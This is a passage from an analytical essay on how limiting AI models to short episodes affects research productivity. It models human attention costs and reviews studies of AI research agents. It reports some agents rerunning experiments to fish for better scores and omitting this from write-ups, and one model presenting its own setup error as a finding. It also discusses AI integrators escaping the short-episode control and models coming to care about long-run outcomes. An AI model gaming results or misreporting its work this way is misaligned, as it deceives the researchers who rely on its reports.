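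A written explanation can also differ from the proof that Lean checked. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not match the written one. The formal result stands, but a researcher who wants to build on the method has to check the written argument separately.

In Gusev and Bernal Neira's work on catalysis, the study of substances that speed up chemical reactions, the agents could only propose laboratory programmes. They screened more than thirty directions and described eight programmes, but no one has run the experiments. Machine learning lies somewhere between mathematics and catalysis, because agents can run most experiments themselves and often get a score straight away. But an improvement may come from chance or a bug, or disappear in a larger model, so a score is a weaker check than a proof.

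## The human who joins the pieces as the bottleneck

Machine learning has no check as reliable as Lean, so under the short-episode restriction a person has to review most results before a project can move on. That person works perhaps 40 hours a week, no matter how many models are running.

### One task from start to finish

Take the researcher who suspects that a lie detector works only on the models its inventors tested. She wants to try it on one new model, a job that would take a colleague an hour. With illustrative times, her part goes like this:

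1. She chooses the task (2 minutes).
2. She writes down what the model needs to know, such as which version of the detector to use and what earlier runs tried (4 minutes).
3. She waits while the model works, which takes none of her attention.
4. She reads the result (4 minutes).
5. She judges whether to believe it. A low score may mean that the detector fails on this model, or that the run mixed up the labels (3 minutes).
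6. She joins the result to the project by updating her notes and her view of what is going on (2 minutes).

Then she chooses again. The task has cost her 15 minutes.

Waiting is the only step the researcher can overlap with the others. If each run takes 45 minutes, four tasks in progress keep her fully occupied. With a fifth, results arrive faster than she can read them.

Often she can't start four tasks at once, because each depends on the result of the one before. Until she has interpreted the low score, she doesn't know whether to test a third model or look for a labelling bug. A chain of ten such tasks takes ten hours, although it needs only two and a half hours of her attention. She can work on another project while she waits, if she can switch between the two without losing track of either.

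### The ceiling on speed

Suppose each episode does work that would take a human L hours, and takes h hours of the integrator's attention. A project that would take her W hours alone then needs W/L episodes and Wh/L hours of her attention, so delegation can make her at most L/h times as fast. In the example, that is 60 ÷ 15, or four times. Faster models and more computers shorten the waiting but don't raise this limit.

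She also has work that she cannot delegate at all, such as agreeing with colleagues what the project is for. If this makes up a share f of the hours that the project would take without AI, then

**speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) × h/L)**

This is a form of Amdahl's law from computer design. If a tenth of a program must run one step at a time, even unlimited processors cannot make the program more than ten times as fast, because that tenth still takes just as long. Likewise, the integrator's speed-up cannot exceed 1/f.

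The table applies the formula to three limits on episode length. The values of h are assumptions: 15 minutes of attention for a one-hour task, one hour for a day's work and three hours for a week's.

| Limit on human-time task length | L/h | Speed-up if f = 50% | f = 20% | f = 10% | f = 5% | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 8 hours | 8 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 8 |
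| 40 hours | 13.3 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| Share of the 40-hour speed kept under the 1-hour limit | 30% | 86% | 65% | 52% | 42% | 30% |

If a fifth of the project needs a person regardless of the limit, a one-hour limit keeps about 65% of the speed that week-long runs would give, and a one-day limit keeps 87%. As that fraction shrinks, work gets faster under every limit, but the one-hour limit gives up a larger share of the possible speed, so a group that learns to delegate more loses more from a short limit.

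The table also assumes that every run succeeds. If half of the week-long runs fail and the integrator has to read the failures too, she spends six hours on each successful week of work. At f = 20%, the speed-up from week-long runs then falls from 3.8 to 3.1. If one-hour runs still always succeed, the speed-up under the one-hour limit is 80% of that.

### Does attention grow as fast as the task?

Most of the loss in the table comes from assuming that, when the limit rises from one hour to 40 hours, the work in each episode grows 40-fold but the human attention it needs grows only 12-fold.

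Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, instead assumes that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, whether it goes into specifying what is wanted, checking the output, correcting errors or dividing up the task. In every task, some fixed fraction of the decisions is new, meaning that the agent cannot guess what the person would want. A better agent reduces the effort per decision, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort. On this assumption, a week-long run would need ten hours of attention instead of three. All three limits would then give the same speed-up, 2.5 times at f = 20%, and the integrator would lose nothing under the one-hour limit.

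The results of Liang's simulations follow from the assumptions and do not test them, and the paper lists ways the assumptions could fail. One high-level instruction might settle many later decisions, and automatic tests might replace much of the reading. Liang thinks the assumptions would most likely fail because an agent learns during a task what the person wants, and so needs less direction as it goes on. Under the restriction, whatever a model learns this way is lost when the episode ends unless somebody writes it down. The restriction would therefore block what may be the main way long runs save human attention.

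### How much attention agents need

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) comes closest to measuring L/h. A METR researcher collected 5,305 transcripts in which seven technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful work. The researcher divided this estimate by each person's active time, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The ratios ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, with a median of 3.9, close to the 4 assumed for one-hour tasks.

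METR treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on the real gain. The language model usually estimated longer times than people did for the same work. Staff also used the agent for extras they would never have built by hand, which made up about 47% of the estimated time in a small sample of one person's work. Half an hour spent reading a result without typing also adds little or nothing to the active time.

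The transcripts give some support to the idea that long tasks need less attention per hour of work. The highest ratio of estimated work to attention, 196, came from a session in which a user asked the agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a written specification. The user sent two messages, and the estimated work was 785 minutes, which implies about four minutes of attention. Other sessions with ratios above 100 were large programming tasks based on plans written beforehand, and the time spent on those plans may not appear in the same session.

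Gusev and Bernal Neira's experience supports Liang's assumption, at least for researchers who want to check everything. Their agents worked for weeks and left them with months of reviewing. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that the bottleneck has moved from producing results to reviewing them, and they suspect they cannot judge some of the results at all.

Their backlog shows that attention limits the pace, but the ratio of work to attention (L/h) could still be high. If each of the 45 potential papers would have taken one person three months, and the two researchers need six months to review everything, L/h is about 11. They could publish without reviewing, but unchecked results may not be valid, and only valid results count as output here.

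Newer models seem to require less human attention for the same result. A pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of active time to make a model-training script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 assigned at random. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. This is one of the few experiments to measure attention directly, though it covers a single metric-driven task.

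Anthropic recorded a similar trend in its internal use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled. If each intervention took as long as before, h fell by 39%. But people may have intervened less because they trusted the agent more, whether or not that trust was justified.

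Research needs more human attention than these averages suggest. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) uses more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, supplied by OpenAI. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more scientific expertise.

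### From saved time to finished research

Timing people at work no longer shows clearly how much AI helps them. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when METR allowed them to use AI. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new participants 4% less, but neither estimate was clearly different from zero.

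METR considers the follow-up unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI. Among those who took part, 30–50% held back some tasks for the same reason. Some also worked on something else while an agent ran, and then found it hard to say how long a task had taken. An integrator works this way too, so a study that times one task at a time will tend to miss what she gains from overlapping them.

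In surveys, people report larger gains from AI in speed than in the value of their work. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in value at between 1.4 and 2 times.

Scientists in general report smaller savings. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists in Britain and the United States, who saved just under seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that is a speed-up of about 1.2 times. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. Respondents also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as one would expect when AI speeds up the steps before a slow one.

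Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) found the same pattern in a randomised trial that let 400 social scientists use Claude Code free for two months. At the six-month mark, the number of empirical projects they had begun was 14% higher than in a control group, but they had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to some. Or coding agents may make projects easier to start without making them much easier to finish.

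### How much of a project needs a person

Estimating f from the diary of a researcher who uses AI gives too high a figure, because the AI has already shortened the work it can help with. METR's transcript study gives the example of someone who spends four hours a day coding with an agent, at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings, which the agent cannot do. Meetings fill half the diary. Without AI, however, the same day's output would have taken 16 hours of coding and four of meetings, so f is only 20%. The formula then gives a speed-up of 2.5, which is METR's figure, whereas an f of 50% would give 1.6.

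The broadest estimate of f comes from Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which draws on 207,000 research sessions. According to a Chinese news summary, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), AI with its current abilities could take over between 27% and 52% of the researcher hours in a new study, with a median of 38%. The median implies an f of 62%, which would limit the speed-up to 1.6 even if the delegated work required no attention. Limiting AI to one-hour tasks would then reduce productivity very little.

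Computational fields have more to gain. In the same summary, output doubles in statistics and nearly doubles in computer science. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), adds that output in these two fields could rise 15- or 16-fold if AI took over every non-physical step. Anthropic's researchers present these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. In Amdahl's formula, a 16-fold gain requires an f of about 6% or less. With the values of h in the table, research under the one-hour limit would then move at about 45% of the speed it would reach with week-long runs.

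The formula also assumes a fixed split between delegated and undelegated work, but researchers can change that split. A researcher with cheap agents might have them run all twenty candidate experiments instead of spending a day choosing one.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, considered what this means at Anthropic, where the average contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and the other half were a strict bottleneck, code output could at most have doubled. Kwa therefore used a standard economic model in which people can partly replace one kind of work with the other:

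**increase in output = (L/h)^(1 − f)**

This type of model, applied to Anthropic's code, estimates that research output increases about 2.8 times, and Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the model. AI also tends to write more lines for the same function, and some of the extra code may be barely useful.

With the values of h in the table and an f of 20%, Kwa's model gives increases of 3.0, 5.3 and 7.9 times for the three limits. The one-hour limit keeps only 38% of the increase from week-long runs, compared with 65% under Amdahl's law. If researchers can change how they work to suit cheap agents, they lose more productivity to a short limit.

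The leading developers show no clear sign yet of reaching a ceiling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on a small team's 11-week examination of the company's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports the team's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck to its continuing over the next year. However, the acceleration could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's staff also work without a one-hour limit, so a group with that limit could still reach its own ceiling much sooner.

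### Making attention go further

Hiring more integrators is a good remedy when projects are separate, since ten people can run ten projects without talking to each other much. Within one project, they have to keep each other informed, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows from six among four people to 28 among eight. Software engineers know this problem from Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late project makes it later. In Liang's model, the best team size falls as agents improve, because each person produces more that the others need to know about.

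Extra integrators need some expertise, though perhaps not the highest level. Anthropic found that Claude Code sessions succeeded more often when the user knew more about the subject, but the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. Junior researchers might therefore handle many of the routine results. Hiring them would let the group recover the lost productivity at extra cost, but it would not reduce the loss as measured here, because the comparison holds the number of people fixed.

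Task templates reduce the time spent writing context, but not the time spent reading and judging. A group that often asks for replications or bug searches can write the instructions once and change a few details each time. If a template cuts the four minutes of writing in the lie-detector example to one, h falls from 15 minutes to 12 and the speed-up at f = 20% rises from 2.5 to 2.8.

Running a batch of similar tasks can save more time. The researcher might test the detector on ten models at once, using one set of instructions and reading all ten scores in one table. If this takes her 50 minutes, each hour of delegated work takes five minutes of her attention, and the speed-up is 3.75. That is almost as high as the speed-up for the week-long runs in the table, although no episode exceeds an hour. She can also spot a strange score more easily when she sees it beside nine others.

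Batching helps little when each task depends on the one before. The researcher can still reduce the wait by using extra computing time. She can start both of the likely next tasks before reading the current result, then discard the one she doesn't need.

The person with the highest ratio in METR's transcript study, 11.6, ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once. His six colleagues averaged between 1.05 and 1.5 agents and had ratios of 2.1 to 6.3. METR could not establish that the parallel work caused the difference, and the additional tasks may have been less valuable. He also wrote detailed plans, with instructions for checking the work, that sometimes let an agent run alone for one to three hours or more. Part of his advantage may therefore have come from long runs, which a strict limit on task length would forbid.

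### Letting an AI do the joining

A model could also do the integrator's job, with every worker still stopping after an hour. It would read each result, decide whether to believe it, update the notes and set the next task, while a person checked in occasionally.

Using an AI to join the pieces removes the bottleneck by removing the restriction to short tasks. Suppose an AI integrator strings together 40 one-hour episodes and a person spends three hours checking the outcome. Then L is 40 and h is 3, as for a week-long run, and the speed-up is the same 3.8. For the person, the arrangement is equivalent to a week-long run, because they give one assignment and receive one result, and a model makes all the decisions in between.

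Using an AI to join the pieces restores the speed but also brings back the safety concerns. An AI integrator has to choose tasks for what they will contribute weeks later, and it controls what the workers are told and what the person hears about them. A developer who wants a good integrator will be tempted to train it on how its projects turn out, which would extend the incentivised episode to the whole project.

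A developer could avoid this by using a model trained only on short tasks, or by training the integrator with MONA's step-by-step approval. But either way, the developer would have given up the limit on deployment, and notes passed along the chain could still change the model's goals.

Carlsmith worried that such a chain would be easy to set up, and it is. METR's most productive Claude Code user sometimes ran a loop that repeatedly fed an agent the same file of instructions until the agent finished the job. The loop kept the agent working with no person in between, although nobody designed it as an AI integrator.

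A model can cut the integrator's reading time while leaving the direction of the project to her. In a single short episode, it could read ten results and rank them by how likely they are to contain a bug. She would then closely read the top three and choose the next task herself.

Such help remains within the restriction only while she actually makes the choices. If the model also suggests the next task and she approves every suggestion after five seconds, the AI is in effect the project's integrator. This may happen without her intending it, since people who stop doing the detailed work can lose the knowledge they need to judge it. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, some already worried about becoming less able to supervise AI.

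*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies track how their researchers divide their time. These records would give better estimates of h and f than any now available. They could also show when an integrator's reviews have become too short to be real reviews.

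## Whether judgement about research direction can be supplied one episode at a time

An integrator who chooses every task herself also supplies the project's research taste, the judgement about which questions, methods and results are worth pursuing and when to give one up. If a model has better taste than she does, limiting it to short tasks may waste that advantage. How much is lost depends on whether the model can use its judgement within one short task, knowing only what she tells it.

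Research taste combines at least four abilities, which need different amounts of a project's history. The table applies them to the lie-detector project.

| Ability | Example | What a fresh episode needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Is it worth asking whether the detector works on other models? | Knowledge of the field and of what the researcher cares about |
| Knowing what would settle it | How many models, and what kinds of lies, would make a convincing test? | The question and a list of available models and data |
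| Noticing a dead end | After five poor results, should she drop the idea or look for a bug? | A record of everything she tried and how carefully she tried it |
| Knowing when a result is good enough | Would the write-up convince a sceptical expert? | The write-up and the data |

A researcher can ask an assistant to suggest a research question or design a test in one short episode. Recognizing a dead end depends most on memory of earlier attempts. Five failures are weak evidence of a dead end if three came from the same bug, and the researcher's notes may not mention the bug. Judging a finished result depends least on memory, and journals and conferences already leave it to reviewers who had no part in the work.

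### The billion-dollar plan

Carlsmith argued that a series of short judgements can steer a long project. In his example, someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI is capable of working out a plan and adapting it as circumstances change. It cares only about the reward for its latest suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward. The work then goes in a loop:

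1. The AI suggests a next step.
2. The person judges how promising the step looks and rewards the AI at once.
3. The person takes the step, tells the AI what happened and asks for another.

If the person can recognise good steps, the AI gets the most reward by suggesting them, and those steps may together lead to the billion dollars. MONA's approval-based training relies on the same idea.

The person has still aimed superhuman intelligence at a distant goal, which is what people feared in the first place. Carlsmith accepts that the AI is applying its abilities to the future, but argues that it does so only as far as this wins approval now. It has no stake of its own in next year's outcome, and so no reason to gather power in the meantime.

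Carlsmith called this a toy example, and he assumed that the person can recognise a good step. In research, months may pass before anyone knows whether a step was good. Suppose a project depends on ten choices, and the integrator picks the right option 80% of the time. If each mistake shows up within a day, she loses a few days. If mistakes show up only at the end, she has an 11% chance of having made all ten choices correctly. With 95% accuracy, the chance is 60%. Most projects fall between these two cases, because they give some early signs of trouble and can succeed despite some wrong choices.

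### How well people and models recognise good research

Experts often disagree about research even when it is finished. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes two trials in which NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An integrator judging a proposed experiment has even less to go on, since she cannot see the results. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) cites experiments in which experts initially preferred ideas written by models, but the advantage narrowed once people carried the ideas out.

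Scientists also tend to favour familiar ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-written ideas based on their own papers. They preferred ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be right than whether it was new. An AI rewarded by such people would learn to make safe, familiar suggestions. The group would then miss some good ideas that a model free to follow its own judgement might have pursued.

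Models cannot yet reliably replace these scientists as judges. Evans found that AI evaluators agreed only weakly with them. But a small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than leading models and matched the consistency of human peer reviewers. Each rating is a single judgement, so developers can teach a model some research taste through very short episodes. However, the ratings do not record how the ideas turned out, so the model learns only the scientists' preferences, including their liking for familiar ideas.

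An integrator may also be able to pass on her taste through examples. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026), agents had to work out what a hidden judge liked from a limited number of scores. The leading models improved as they received more scores, although by default they did not use everything available. A researcher could similarly attach twenty old ideas, with her verdicts, to each request for new ones.

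### Six days on an open question

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can supply the judgement for a whole project. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked members of the original teams to grade the results as they would conference submissions. One question was about the structure of language models' personas and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data has changed in character.

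Each agent had graphics processors, full internet access and $3,000 of model credit. Both ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, agent software that works with models from different companies. The team allowed five days, then added a sixth when both agents submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer would have rejected.

The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 and the paper on tables scored 1, both clear rejections. The agents had managed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the graders thought their first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to the human teams' own early ideas. The trouble came afterwards. Kirgis and colleagues identified five failures:

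- Poor judgement about the standard for publication. The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
- Uncreative responses to problems. When reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats or narrowed their claims.
- Poor backtracking. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed course again, though it had more than 100 hours left.
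- Poor awareness of resources. Both agents spent less than half of their model credit. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
- Instruction drift. The agents gradually stopped following rules about exploration, outside reviews and length. NeurIPS would have rejected both papers unread for exceeding the page limit.

Both agents abandoned their most ambitious targets within ten hours, usually after a small experiment that could not have settled the matter.

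Kirgis and colleagues ran the question about tables again with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. The agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found a real dataset in which the data had changed, whereas the earlier agents had relied mainly on artificial datasets. But it made most of the same mistakes, and its draft had no novel contribution.

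The experiment also included something close to a short-episode review. The OpenClaw agents could send their papers to a subagent that saw only the finished document and a review form. The subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents carried on with minor revisions. An integrator who read the same review on the second day could have started again with most of the time and money left.

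She would still have had to interpret the review. It listed the fatal objections among many minor ones. Both papers deserved rejection, so nobody knows whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one. A rejection also doesn't show whether the idea was bad or the test was too weak, the distinction the agents kept missing.

A software bug accidentally tested the effect of memory loss by forcing the agent working on tables to restart 14 times and the persona agent five times. Each restart erased the agent's accumulated context, leaving its project files and a short summary. Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in the quality of the papers or the kinds of failure. Two runs on different questions are weak evidence, but they suggest that these agents lacked judgement more than memory.

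Two papers are also a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to deliver a paper and could not report failure instead. The human authors had worked for much longer than the agents' six days, but Kirgis and colleagues doubt that extra time would have helped the agents, because the graders mainly objected to the choice of experiments and data.

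### Epoch AI's tests

The research group Epoch AI set agents a task with a measurable target and still found a large gap. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents tried to invent a training technique as good as SDPO, which came from a recent human paper they had not seen. SDPO has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

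GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, or 35% if one ignores how much its method slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as a way to "fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. An integrator can recognise a good step only if she knows what happened in the previous one, so she would have to check the logs if she received reports like these.

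Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they didn't match its result either. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several negative experiments, even though the approach works. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

Epoch has also tested models on its staff's regular work, such as planning research projects and analysing data, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the leading models met 65% of those standards on average. They suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing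 answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 reached 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious fault in a model that is supposed to judge its own project.

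### Directions from a single short run

Zhong and colleagues came close to testing what happens when a researcher asks for a direction in one sitting. Their agents could search a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and had at most 20 steps to write a research proposal. The team compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers that people published in the same fields in 2026. The proposals resembled those papers much less than the papers resembled one another, about 26% as much in the literature they cited and 18% as much in their ideas.

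The proposals shared problems and motivations with the human papers much more often than they shared methods. Human papers also share problems with each other more often than methods, which explains part of the difference. But the pattern matches Epoch's finding that models suggest good directions and weaker experiments.

Resembling human work is a poor measure of quality by itself. The model that matched the most human ideas, Llama 4 Scout, received the worst ratings from expert reviewers. Those reviewers read a sample of proposals and 2026 papers without knowing which was which, and scored them from 0 to 100:

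| | 2026 papers | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 63 | 58 |
| Contribution | 54 | 45 |
| Feasibility | 75 | 64 |
| Expected success | 71 | 50 |

The reviewers judged the proposals to be almost as well written as the papers but much less likely to work. This partly supports Carlsmith, because the reviewers recognized doubtful plans even when they were well presented. However, nobody has carried out the proposals to test these predictions. The reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals came from an AI, which may have influenced their scores.

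Proposals that resembled no 2026 paper did worst, averaging 47 for expected success. The reviewers scored unusual human papers slightly higher than typical ones, so a preference for familiar ideas doesn't explain this result. Most of the unusual proposals therefore seem to have been weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. The results may understate what the best systems can do, because several of the models were small and inexpensive.

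Many fresh copies also produce less varied ideas than many people do. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that models' ideas cover a substantially narrower range of problems and contributions than human ideas based on the same literature. An integrator can widen the range somewhat by giving each copy a different topic. When Zhong and colleagues did this, four of their six models drew on a wider range of sources than the human papers did, but their ideas were only slightly more like human research.

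### Choosing experiments when there is a score

Models do much better when the problem is fixed and results come quickly. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a model chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The eight tasks included choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each run had up to 40 hours of computing on one processor. Twenty-four human experts did the same job with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

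The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run by the model cost about $280, compared with $9,100 for an expert. The models' computing efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented method among 540 of the models' submissions. The human experts didn't invent any either, so this may not be a handicap on short, well-defined problems. The models' advantage depends heavily on having a score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts had seen their scores, and with only four tasks the drop could be due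 to chance.

Separating the choice of experiments from the coding did not measurably reduce performance. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 when it worked through the coding agent and 0.80 when it did everything itself. An integrator can therefore probably delegate single experiments, sending a written description and receiving a report, without much loss. But in these tests the model choosing the experiments kept track of the whole project. A test that used a fresh copy of the model for each choice, with only the earlier reports to read, would measure the restriction's effect more directly.

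Written rules can supply some of the judgement that models lack. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In the speed-run described earlier, Prime Intellect gave agents a slightly too large estimate of this random variation. About 62 of 100 runs measured it themselves, and those runs were concentrated among the best results. A researcher can add "repeat the baseline three times and report the spread" to every task, so that this step doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

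### When long runs save attention

If an agent cannot direct a project well, a person has to do it whether or not a restriction applies. The assumptions from the previous section give a rough threshold. Reading the result of a week-long run takes the integrator three hours. Directing the same 40 hours of work in one-hour tasks takes her ten. If a proportion q of week-long runs produces something usable, each usable result costs her 3/q hours, so long runs save her time only if

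**3/q < 10, or q > 30%**

Under a one-day limit, she needs only five hours to direct the work, so the threshold rises to 60%. Both thresholds hold only if the projects she directs herself always succeed. If half of them fail, both thresholds halve.

Neither of the main runs in the Kirgis experiment produced a usable paper. A group with agents like these would choose to direct open-ended projects itself even if it were free to use long runs, so the restriction would barely reduce its productivity. If good AI reviewers discarded hopeless papers before a researcher read them, long runs could save time even with a lower share of usable papers. Careful reading would raise the share needed, and Kirgis and colleagues say that grading a paper in depth takes days, which would eliminate the saving.

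Metric-driven projects are probably well past the threshold, since a score quickly shows which runs are worth reading. Open-ended projects may follow. Kirgis and colleagues mention a test in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times, keeping notes on what they learned, and did not improve. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models, including Fable 5.2, are the first to improve substantially over ten games.

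### Whether short training can teach taste

Human researchers develop judgement about which directions to pursue largely by seeing how their own projects turn out. A model whose training rewards stop after an hour never learns whether an experiment it proposed led to months of wasted work. If models can learn this judgement only from long projects, training them only on short ones will prevent them from acquiring it. The restriction could then reduce research productivity only slightly today, while all models lack this judgement, and a great deal in a few years.

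Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that developers may not yet be training for this skill directly, and that the rapid progress in their tests may be a by-product of improving general ability. But the models they tested had received whatever long training their developers chose to give them, so the progress does not show what short training could achieve alone.

A developer could also teach judgement from finished projects. The model reads the record of a project up to some point and predicts what the next experiment will show. The developer can immediately compare the prediction with the recorded result, so the training episode takes minutes even though the experiment may have taken months. The model can't influence a result that is already fixed, so this method avoids the problem that arose when MONA's developers based approval on outcomes.

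Jaffe and Sherburn tested models on predictions of this kind. They gave the models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier scores from the same runs, and asked for the next score. The simplest guess is that the score will stay the same. The best models had closed about half the gap between the error of that guess and the unavoidable error due to chance. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

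Those experiments were quick and had clear scores. Records of open-ended research are less useful for training because they cover only the experiments that somebody ran, so we can't learn from them whether an idea that everyone dropped after one weak test would have worked. Published papers also leave out many of the failures. Training a model to judge which projects will succeed also doesn't guarantee a short goal horizon. The model might come to care about the projects' success, just as Carlsmith's model might come to care about next year's profit.

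## What short episodes give back by being easier to check

Handoffs, demands on human attention and missing judgement all reduce what a group gets out of short episodes. Their main advantage is that the results are easier to check.

Suppose the researcher with the lie detector has an AI spend an hour measuring how well one named detector works on one named model. The run returns a single score, the code and a few hundred labelled examples. She knows what a correct answer should contain, and by reading twenty examples she can see whether the code has swapped the labels for lies and true statements. If it has, she loses an hour of AI work. A week-long run would give her a draft paper arguing that lie detectors don't transfer between models. Thirty later experiments might depend on the same swapped labels, and she would have to trace the conclusion back through them to find the mistake.

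### The cost of a checked chain

We can roughly estimate the gain by assuming, as Ord does, that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work. Suppose the agent splits a project that would take a human T hours into pieces that would each take a human L hours. Someone checks each piece, and the agent repeats any piece that fails. Assume the checking is perfect and takes no time or effort.

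1. The project contains T/L pieces.
2. The agent gets a piece right with a chance of 2^(−L/H), where H is its 50% time horizon. It therefore needs 2^(L/H) attempts on average, just as something with a one-in-four chance takes four attempts on average.
3. Each attempt takes L hours, whether or not it succeeds.

Multiplying these together gives

**expected number of checks = (T/L) × 2^(L/H)**

**expected AI work = T × 2^(L/H)**

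For a 48-hour project and an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the results are:

| Length of each piece | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected checks | Expected AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours (uncut) | 6% | 16 | 768 hours |
| 24 hours | 25% | 8 | 192 hours |
| 12 hours | 50% | 8 | 96 hours |
| 8 hours | 63% | 10 | 76 hours |
| 4 hours | 79% | 15 | 60 hours |
| 1 hour | 94% | 51 | 51 hours |

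Most of the saving comes from the first few divisions of the project. An average 48-hour run goes well for about 16 hours, and the AI then spends the other 32 building on a fault. Dividing the project into four pieces removes seven-eighths of the AI work and half of the checks.

The number of checks is lowest when each piece is about 1.44 times the time horizon, or 17 hours here. Below that length, shorter pieces save AI work but add checks. Going from four-hour to one-hour pieces saves about ten hours of AI work and adds 36 checks.

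Short pieces take less time to check, however. If a person spends three hours checking each uncut run, one hour checking each eight-hour piece and 15 minutes checking each one-hour piece, as assumed earlier, the project takes about 48 hours of her attention with uncut runs, 10 with eight-hour pieces and 13 with one-hour pieces.

The best length depends on what each attempt costs besides the work itself. If catching up and checking together cost as much as c hours of AI work, the total cost is lowest when

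**L × (L + c) = 1.44 × c × H**

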